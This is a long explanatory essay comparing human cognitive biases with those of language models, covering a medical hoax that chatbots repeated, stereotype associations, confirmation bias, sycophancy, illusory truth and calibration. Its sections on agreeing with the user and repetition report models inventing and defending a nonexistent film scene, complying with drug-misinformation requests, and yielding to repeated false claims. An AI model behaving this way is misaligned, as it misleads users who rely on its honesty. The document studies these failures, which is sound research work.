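The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The condition's name was wrong for an eye problem, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. The lead author's university did not exist, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the listed funders included the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

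Chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. By 2026 some chatbots suggested bixonimania to users who listed only the symptoms. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several systems began to give corrected answers.

The mechanism differs from that of the knuckle myth, which people have repeated for generations even though the truth also appears in many places. Bixonimania started with only three documents, but nothing on the web contradicted the papers until the hoax became known, and a false claim needs less repetition when nothing contradicts it. Chatbots with web search may also have found the papers while answering, instead of learning about the disease in training. The published examples don't show which explanation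 is right or how often chatbots fell for the hoax.

People missed the clues as well. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the fake studies, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. The researchers who cited the study may not have read it, or may have taken the reference from a chatbot. Either way, the error had spread from a preprint to the medical literature, where later models could learn it from a more respectable source.

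### Social associations

A stereotype can influence a model even if its training text never states it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed this with word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They adapted the implicit association test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped.

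An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues compared similarities instead. Let cos(w, a) be the cosine similarity of two word embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w, a set of pleasant words A and a set of unpleasant words B, the association is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

For a set of flowers X and a set of insects Y, the size of the effect is

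d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Suppose "rose" has an average similarity of 0.34 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones. Its association is the difference, 0.14. If "tulip" scores 0.02, "moth" −0.02 and "wasp" −0.14, the flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.08. Dividing the difference between these averages, 0.16, by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.10, gives a d of 1.6. A d of zero would mean that neither group was more strongly associated with the pleasant words than the other.

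Caliskan and colleagues tested word embeddings trained on a large collection of web pages. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names were closer to them than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were more associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The associations ran in the same directions as those found in people, but the effect sizes aren't comparable because the human test measures variation among people and the embedding test measures variation among words.

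Some of these associations reflect real conditions. Occupations that the embeddings associated more closely with women tended to have a higher percentage of women workers, with a correlation of about 0.9. An association can lead to an unfair judgement about one applicant even when it describes the workforce accurately.

Post-training teaches modern chatbots to reject stereotypes, and they usually do so when someone asks directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested whether chatbots still associate groups with stereotypes in a less direct task. They gave eight chatbots two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words such as "management", "salary", "home" and "family", then told them to write one of the names next to each word. Across tests of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, they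 found widespread bias that matched the stereotypes in society.

A second test asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two people should get which job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory posts. These results are more worrying than those from the word lists, because a list that forces a choice between Ben and Julia gives a model little besides the stereotype on which to base its answer. A model might also recognise the word-list format from published psychology tests and complete the expected pattern. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't establish how strong such associations are in 2026 models. They show that learning to deny a stereotype doesn't necessarily remove the association behind it.

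### Skewed samples in people

People also learn from an unrepresentative sample of the world, and their memories skew it further. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in third place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people apparently took this ease as a sign of frequency.

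In another experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Those names were also easier to remember.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, found similar errors about causes of death. Most participants thought that accidents killed more Americans than strokes, but strokes killed almost twice as many. They also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), by Combs and Slovic, compared these judgements with the coverage in two newspapers. The newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, although disease killed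 roughly 100 times as many people.

Klaus Fiedler, a psychologist, argued in *Beware of Samples!* (2000) that many biased judgements don't require faulty reasoning. People may reason sensibly from their evidence and still be wrong because of how they got it. For example, suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and a scan detects 8 of them but also gives false alarms for 95 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or about 8%, have cancer.

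A student who studies ten women with cancer and ten without will see about eight positive scans in the first group and one in the second. From this sample, the student would estimate that 89% of women with a positive scan (eight out of nine) have cancer. The division is correct, but the estimate is too high because cancer is far more common in the sample than in the population. Fiedler argues that people are poor at noticing and correcting for this kind of distortion.

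### Whether the cause is shared

Fiedler's argument applies to any learner, so the cause it describes is a good candidate for a statistical cause shared by people and models. Developers can filter the training text or give some sources more weight, but pretraining itself fits a model to the sample without correcting for what people tend to write about, such as homicide more than disease. If the cause is shared, changing the sample should change the error in both people and models.

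The evidence that patterns in the data cause errors is stronger for models than for people. Kandpal and colleagues' model became less accurate when they deleted documents from its training data, and changing the ratio of common to rare facts altered the rate of overshadowing. In people, the study of causes of death found only that judgements and newspaper coverage were skewed in similar ways. People may overestimate murders and tornadoes partly because they are frightening, regardless of newspaper coverage. Tversky and Kahneman did establish a cause with their lists of names, since swapping which sex had the famous names also swapped people's answers. But each list had nearly equal numbers of men and women, so the distortion must have come from memory rather than the sample.

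Overshadowing is the closest parallel to that experiment. The participants had heard all the names, and the models had seen the less common facts, but in both cases stronger memories or associations dominated the answer. The behaviour is similar, and perhaps the general form of the problem is too, but this doesn't mean that human recall works like competition among attention heads. The mistake about the letter K is another reason for caution, because people make it by searching their memory for words by first letter, and nothing in token prediction requires a model to search that way.

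The sampling account explains the other errors less well. Someone who reads that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* has all the evidence needed to answer the question in either direction, and so did GPT-3. A better way of learning from the same sample would have been enough. Likewise, the cipher's rule allows only one correct answer, however unusual the sentence. The prior preference for common text comes from the sample, but the failure to apply the rule does not.

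When people and models show the same bias, as with social stereotypes and popular myths, they may have learned it separately from similar evidence, or the model may have copied it from what people wrote. For example, a model that overestimates deaths from tornadoes could have learned this from the number of news stories about tornadoes, as people may have done, or from sentences claiming that tornadoes are a leading cause of death. The bias would have the same cause in people and the model only in the first case. To test the two explanations separately, researchers could train one model on text with skewed coverage but no statements about risk, and another on text with balanced coverage that still includes the mistaken statements.

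## Do models share confirmation bias and other human biases?

Confirmation bias favours whatever answer a person already has, whereas a stereotype or popular myth pushes everyone who has learned it towards the same answer. Confirmation bias can affect how people seek, weigh and interpret evidence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask only about symptoms of pneumonia, give a positive test more weight than an equally reliable negative one, or see signs of pneumonia in an unclear X-ray. Language models also tend to seek evidence that fits their guess. But when researchers measured how models weigh evidence, they found something closer to the opposite of confirmation bias.

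### Seeking evidence

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set obeyed it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will often try 8, 10, 12. Every set that fits this guess also fits the real rule, so the person keeps getting a yes and grows more confident without learning that the rule is broader. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule but still gets a yes.

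*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which 21 people eventually found the rule, but only six were right the first time they announced one. Those six had made an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their guess for every test that fitted it. People whose first announcement was wrong had made an average of 0.24.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that positive testing, which means trying examples that fit one's guess, is often sensible. Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the cases:

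| The guess is… | Examples that fit the guess | Examples that don't fit the guess |
|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | can't expose the mistake | can expose it |
| broader than the rule | can expose it | can't expose it |
| partly overlapping with the rule | can expose it | can expose it |
| entirely separate from the rule | always expose it | can expose it |

Wason's task is designed to produce guesses that are too narrow, the only kind of mistake that positive testing can never reveal. In other situations, positive testing may be the better strategy. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, and a forager believes that these are the 50 red ones. In fact, 40 red mushrooms and 10 brown ones are poisonous. Testing a random red mushroom has a 20% chance of proving the forager wrong (10 in 50), but testing a random mushroom of another colour has only about a 1% chance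 (10 in 950). Preferring positive tests is therefore not irrational in itself, but it fails when the guess is too narrow, which the guesser can't know in advance.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to 11 models, counting three sizes of Qwen3 twice because they ran each with and without written reasoning. Every game began with three numbers that fitted four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they obeyed the rule.

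All 11 models favoured positive tests, making between 0.14 and 0.72 tests that contradicted their hypothesis for each one that fitted it. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of 80 games. The most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as Wason's participants, 72% of whom eventually found the rule. The comparison is rough because the rules differed and a model needed only one correct guess in 45 rounds.

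Models that made more contradicting tests generally found more rules, but written reasoning seems to have helped in some other way. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under one, the model had to pick a property of its last three numbers and try the opposite. Under the other, it had to find two rules at once, one for the sets that obey the hidden rule and one for all the rest. With these instructions, average success rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned first. The other five models' average rose from 19% to 25% when they tried opposites but fell to 13% when they had to find two rules. The instructions gave no information about the hidden rule, so the improvement is stronger evidence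 than the correlation was that the choice of tests matters, at least for models that reason first.

Wason's task is famous, so it may appear in a model's training data. The model could then repeat the textbook solution, which would hide a bias, or the usual human mistake, which would look like one. Jhaveri and colleagues used new rules, and Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories of things. In one of the category games, the starting examples were a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and the hidden rule was "animals". The examples were all vertebrates, so a model could easily guess a rule that was too narrow. The model had 20 turns to find the rule, and a separate copy of the same model judged its tests and guesses.

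Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, and only 27.3% of its tests were positive. Among models without written reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the most successful, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of its games. GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12% of its games despite its written reasoning. The judging copies sometimes made mistakes, but these had no clear effect on the results.

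The design favors models that test examples that don't fit their guess, because the starting examples always come from a category narrower than the rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy is not always best. Stronger models may also have succeeded for other reasons, such as avoiding irrelevant guesses. In 23 of the 25 games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about spelling, for example that all the words began with "a". This result is hard to interpret, because a lost game runs for the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for strange guesses.

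### Weighing evidence

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how models respond to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, and calculated its confidence from the probability it gave each answer. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictional model that they described as 50% to 100% accurate. The researchers could therefore make this adviser agree, disagree or give no answer.

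In the second round, Gemma's prompt included either its first answer or "xx" in its place. Nobody can run this comparison on people, because they remember their first answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

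In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had really given, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. Still, it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The effect depended on the stated source of the first answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar result for six recent open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

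Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. People show it too. For instance, after deciding which way a field of dots is moving, they shift their estimate of the exact direction to match that decision. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that people and models both try to stay consistent with themselves. A simpler explanation is that models learn the bias from their training text. Someone who writes "My answer is b" usually then defends b, so a model that has learned to continue such text will tend to do the same. It should be less likely to defend an answer that someone else gave.

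To judge whether Gemma weighed the advice correctly, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a chooses the other one. The model's confidence should become

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With 80% confidence and a 70% accurate adviser, this gives

p′ = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

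The model should lose about 17 percentage points of confidence but keep its answer. If the same adviser agreed, the model's confidence should rise to about 90%.

When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. In the example, a drop 2.58 times as large would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other answer.

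The formula also shows when a model should switch. Its confidence falls below one half only if p is less than a, so it should give way only to an adviser whose accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma gave way much more readily when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
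| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Between two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have made no difference.

Kumaran and colleagues found little sign that Gemma gave extra weight to advice that agreed with its first answer, as a model with confirmation bias would. They couldn't test this properly when the first answer was visible, because Gemma's confidence was already above 90% in most of those trials. Their result also covers only how models weigh evidence they are given, so models may still prefer positive tests when they choose the evidence themselves.

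In an ordinary chat the first answer remains visible, so choice-supportive bias and oversensitivity to contradiction can act at the same time. Compared with Bayes' rule, Gemma was about 21 percentage points overconfident when its answer was visible and it received no advice, and 30 points underconfident when its answer was hidden and it received contrary advice. When its answer was visible and it received contrary advice, the two errors largely cancelled out, and it was only about 9 points overconfident. GPT-4o also showed both biases. Like Gemma, o1-preview tended to stick with visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to the necessary probabilities.

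### Agreeing with the user

Choice-supportive bias makes a model favour its own first answer, whereas sycophancy makes it favour the user's opinion. The two conflict when the user disagrees with that answer, and the model may either reject a valid correction or give up a correct answer.

A model can accept a user's false premise and then defend what it invented in the same conversation. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) asked ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in detail. His group then asked five leading models about other scenes that don't exist, and found that models may defend their inventions even when someone challenges them with facts.

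Kumaran and colleagues argue that oversensitivity to contradiction is different from sycophancy, though the two look similar. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overweighted only disagreement. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why the model changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it. They suspect that post-training on people's preferences makes models defer too readily, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

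Direct pressure from a user can be very effective at changing a model's answers, as it was when Wu pressed models to reconsider their choices. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried to talk models out of correct answers to exam questions and into correct answers they had missed. After sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of the questions correctly. A model that ignored all persuasion would do better on that test but would also reject valid corrections, so models need to be tested with both misleading and corrective persuasion.

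Sycophancy can also override knowledge that a model demonstrably has. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this by asking models to write misinformation that treated the brand and generic names of one drug as different medicines. The models could match the names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt said that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32. A test of factual recall would not have revealed the problem, because the models had the knowledge to recognize that the requests made no sense.

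### Logic problems and moral dilemmas

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. An example is the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and more likely to reject a valid one when they don't.

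In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave such problems to people and several models. Both groups were more accurate when logic and common belief pointed to the same answer. They also did better on another of Wason's puzzles, in which the player turns over cards to check a rule, when the rule described a realistic situation instead of an arbitrary pattern.

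Models and people behave very similarly here, but the causes may differ. A believable conclusion is usually also likely text, so a model biased towards common text will tend to accept it, much as GPT-4 tended to produce common sentences when it decoded a cipher. People may fall back on what they believe because working through the logic takes effort. In both cases, knowledge about the world interferes with judging whether one statement follows from another.

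Models can also have a stronger form of a human bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of Americans on moral dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule to bring about a better result. People are often more reluctant to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing, and the models favoured inaction even more strongly.

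Most of the models also tended to answer "no", but the people did not. A model with this tendency might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Its advice would then depend on how the question was worded. Someone could defend a preference for inaction, but nobody could follow both of these answers.

### Repeating a false statement

People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they have encountered it before. This is called the illusory truth effect, a term that EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* traces to a 1977 study in which college students judged whether plausible trivia statements were true. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*,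 Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) describe the usual explanation, which is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues tested whether repetition has a similar effect on models. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models up to 50 times in the same conversation. The Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

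The other models did better, affirming false statements under repetition at rates from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, Kelley writes in the University of Arizona's account, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. This fits the earlier evidence that models are less reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training text.

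The effect looks like the human one, but it doesn't have to come from a feeling that the statement is familiar. In the usual human experiment, nobody presses the participants to agree. A user who makes the same claim 50 times is plainly insisting on it, so a model may agree out of sycophancy. Each repetition also stays in the conversation, which can make agreement a more likely continuation.

The effect on models also seems to end with the conversation. When the researchers showed four of the models their mistaken replies in new conversations, the models corrected every one. A person who has heard a claim many times can't start afresh like this. Repetition in the training text is a better parallel to hearing a claim repeatedly, since it changes the model's parameters and so persists across conversations.

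Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the weaknesses remain unfixed after three years of research. The results don't establish this for current models, because the seven models tested date from 2022 to early 2025. The large gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that developers had already made progress on this particular problem.

### Wording and newer models

Small changes in a prompt can have large effects on these biases. When the prompt added permission to refuse, GPT-4o went from rejecting none of the drug requests to rejecting 31 of 50. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that the strength of choice-supportive bias varied greatly with how the prompt was written and how much context the model kept. The bias also grew when the prompt presented the model as being in control.

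A model's biases can be real even if they change with the wording of the prompt, since people are sensitive to wording too. Framing effects are purely responses to wording, as when people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". But because wording matters, a percentage from one prompt describes the model's behaviour in that situation, not a fixed trait. Comparisons with people are also less reliable when the people and the models receive different instructions.

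Some biases are weaker in newer or larger models. Zhuang and colleagues report that larger models may have less choice-supportive bias, and that some models outperformed the 284 people in their study on similar tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat mostly tested examples that didn't fit its guesses, unlike the models without written reasoning. But Tan and colleagues found that sycophancy increased in newer open models. A bias may also have faded between two models because developers trained on the test for it, so a new version of the task, like the one with animals, is more informative than another run of the old one.

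### Where the biases come from

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases originate in pretraining or in later training. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers repeated every combination three times with different random settings. If fine-tuning creates the biases, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases. If pretraining creates them, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar biases, whichever collection they were fine-tuned on.

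The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing a neutral question with a version that invites the bias. For example, people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen. To test this, the researchers asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicated the expected human bias and negative scores its opposite.

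Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers compared these groupings using a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and clearly separate, and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

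Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but a score of 0.104 still indicates considerable overlap. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, so pretraining text alone may not explain the difference. The researchers fine-tuned on sample answers, not on people's preferences between answers, so their results provide little evidence about preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy.

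The belief bias scores complicate the conclusion further. On invalid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero, but the developers' original fine-tuning raised OLMo's score to 0.53 and T5's to 0.39. On valid arguments, T5's score rose to 0.50, while OLMo's fell to −0.32, which reverses the human pattern. After the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of each model were still biased in that model's original direction.

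Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, the pretrained models may have answered these questions too poorly for any bias to show. In either case, researchers would have missed the belief bias if they had tested only the pretrained models, and might have attributed it to the fine-tuning data if they had tested only the fine-tuned ones.

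Cheung and colleagues reached a different conclusion about moral dilemmas. They compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and traced both the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no" mainly to that fine-tuning. The two results are compatible, because different biases can have different origins. Developers train chatbots to be cautious about causing harm, which could easily make them favour inaction, but they have no similar reason to teach a model to accept invalid arguments.

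Neither experiment shows whether a model copied a bias from people or developed it for the same reason they did. Any learner that tests its guesses might adopt positive testing because it often works, but a model could also have learned it from the many examples in its training text. Training a model only on records of tests and their results, without human explanations or human choices of what to test, would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

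Later training can weaken a model's confirmation bias, whatever its source. Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play the number game with an instruction to try opposites, then fine-tuned it on the tests it had proposed. It then found more rules than before without being given the instruction. It also improved at competition mathematics when the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. On one set of problems, the share it eventually solved rose from 33% to 60%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter version were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because it already solved 73% of those problems.

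## How well do people and models know when they are wrong?

Qwen3-8B could often correct its mathematical mistakes once Jhaveri and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong. People and models usually aren't told, so they have to estimate how likely their answers are to be right. Both tend to be overconfident on hard questions, but how overconfident they are depends heavily on which questions researchers choose and how they measure confidence.

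### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

When confidence varies from one answer to the next, researchers usually sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

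ECE = sum over all bins of (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Now add 100 answers at 60% confidence to the example, 80 of them right. Both bins have a gap of 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points. But average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so overall overconfidence is zero. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report both figures, because ECE hides the direction of an error and the overall difference lets opposite errors cancel out.

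Neither figure measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1. The model in the example scores 0.43 because its more confident answers are less often right.

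Someone who gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because listeners can't use that constant 70% to tell which answers to reject. Someone who gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, however many answers are wrong, and listeners could learn to reject anything below 99%.

Papers sometimes call people or models calibrated when the evidence shows only that they are right more often when they are more confident. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) does this for both human experts and models. For the models, it ranked how strongly each one preferred one version of an abstract to another, and a ranking can't show whether 80% confidence means 80% accuracy. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good answers. Kalai and colleagues point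 out that a model that got everything wrong would have no calibration error if it gave every answer 0% confidence.

### Overconfidence in people

In a typical experiment, participants choose between two answers to a general knowledge question and rate their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on questions they got right less than about 75% of the time, and underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

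*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed research on calibration up to 1980. The abstract of a 1981 version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes weather forecasters as quite well calibrated and notes that they typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities. Forecasters also get quick feedback, since they soon find out whether it rained.

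Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements can produce overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time. For example, someone taking a quiz might have a 75% chance of being right on every question. If they sense this with some random error, they might state 65% confidence on half the questions and 85% on the other half. Their average confidence is exactly right, but a researcher who groups the answers by confidence will find the person overconfident by 10 points at 85% and underconfident by 10 points at 65%.

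A similar argument applies to the hard-easy effect. If a person's accuracy falls from 90% on an easy quiz to 60% on a hard one, while their confidence falls only from 80% to 70%, they are underconfident on the first quiz and overconfident on the second. A weak response to difficulty is enough to produce this pattern. Wishful thinking may add to it, but the pattern alone is not evidence of wishful thinking. Whatever the cause, anyone who relies on the 70% will be wrong more often than they expect.

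The word "overconfidence" also covers several errors. In *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguished overestimating one's performance (overestimation), wrongly believing that one did better than others (overplacement), and being too sure that one knows the truth (overprecision). Moore also co-wrote the 2026 paper on models, which gives the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimated her score but was too certain of the estimate. In most comparisons of people and models, researchers ask only how sure the person or model is of a single answer. They can't separate overestimation from overprecision this way, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right.

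### The hard-easy effect in models

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The 9-point gap therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and the same models could have been underconfident on average with an easier mix.

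The researchers created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model must predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then state its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. Average confidence was too high for the 1-year range (34.2%, against a real probability of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year range (80.5%, against 92.0%).

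The five models that developers marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others. On LifeEval, their average confidence was 53.5%, their real chance of being right was 54.2%, and their ECE was 3.7 points. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence with a 52.8% chance of being right, and their ECE was 15 points. Claude 3 Haiku was the most overconfident, with 79.8% confidence and a 53.0% chance of being right. The models may have seen the life tables in training, which should have helped both their predictions and their confidence estimates. Across all the question sets, the researchers left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them.

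This is good evidence that a system can show the hard-easy effect without having self-esteem to protect. Any estimate that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce the effect, so people and models could share a statistical cause. But models also learned from people how to talk about confidence. The non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval replies, much as people round their estimates. Some of the models' insensitivity to difficulty may come from imitating such habits.

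### Probabilities, percentages and tone

A model can reveal its confidence through the probabilities of its tokens, through a percentage or phrase it gives when asked, or through the tone of an ordinary answer. Token probabilities are an implicit measure of confidence because the model doesn't have to report them. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) compares such measures with experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are more confident about.

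A model's stated confidence can disagree with its token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested models on 2,487 questions from a medical exam. When asked how confident they were, the models gave median confidences of 90% to 100% and consistently stayed above 80%, whether or not the answer was right. Their token probabilities were also high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model chose the wrong option, it had often spread its probability over several options.

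Michael and colleagues found a less favourable result for token probabilities. In GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher. This is compatible with the more favourable result, because token probabilities can rank answers well even if they are all too high. The models in their study also reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely, even if the reasoning was poor.

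Developers don't always make token probabilities available, but researchers can still test a model's calibration by asking it the same question 100 times and measuring how often it gives the same answer, a method described in heise online's *SimpleQA*. In OpenAI's results from 2024, more frequent answers were more likely to be right. However, a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would still appear completely certain.

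Stated confidence can be almost useless for finding mistakes. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), DeepSeek V3 gave high confidence scores (8 or more) to 98.5% of its right answers and 94.3% of its wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

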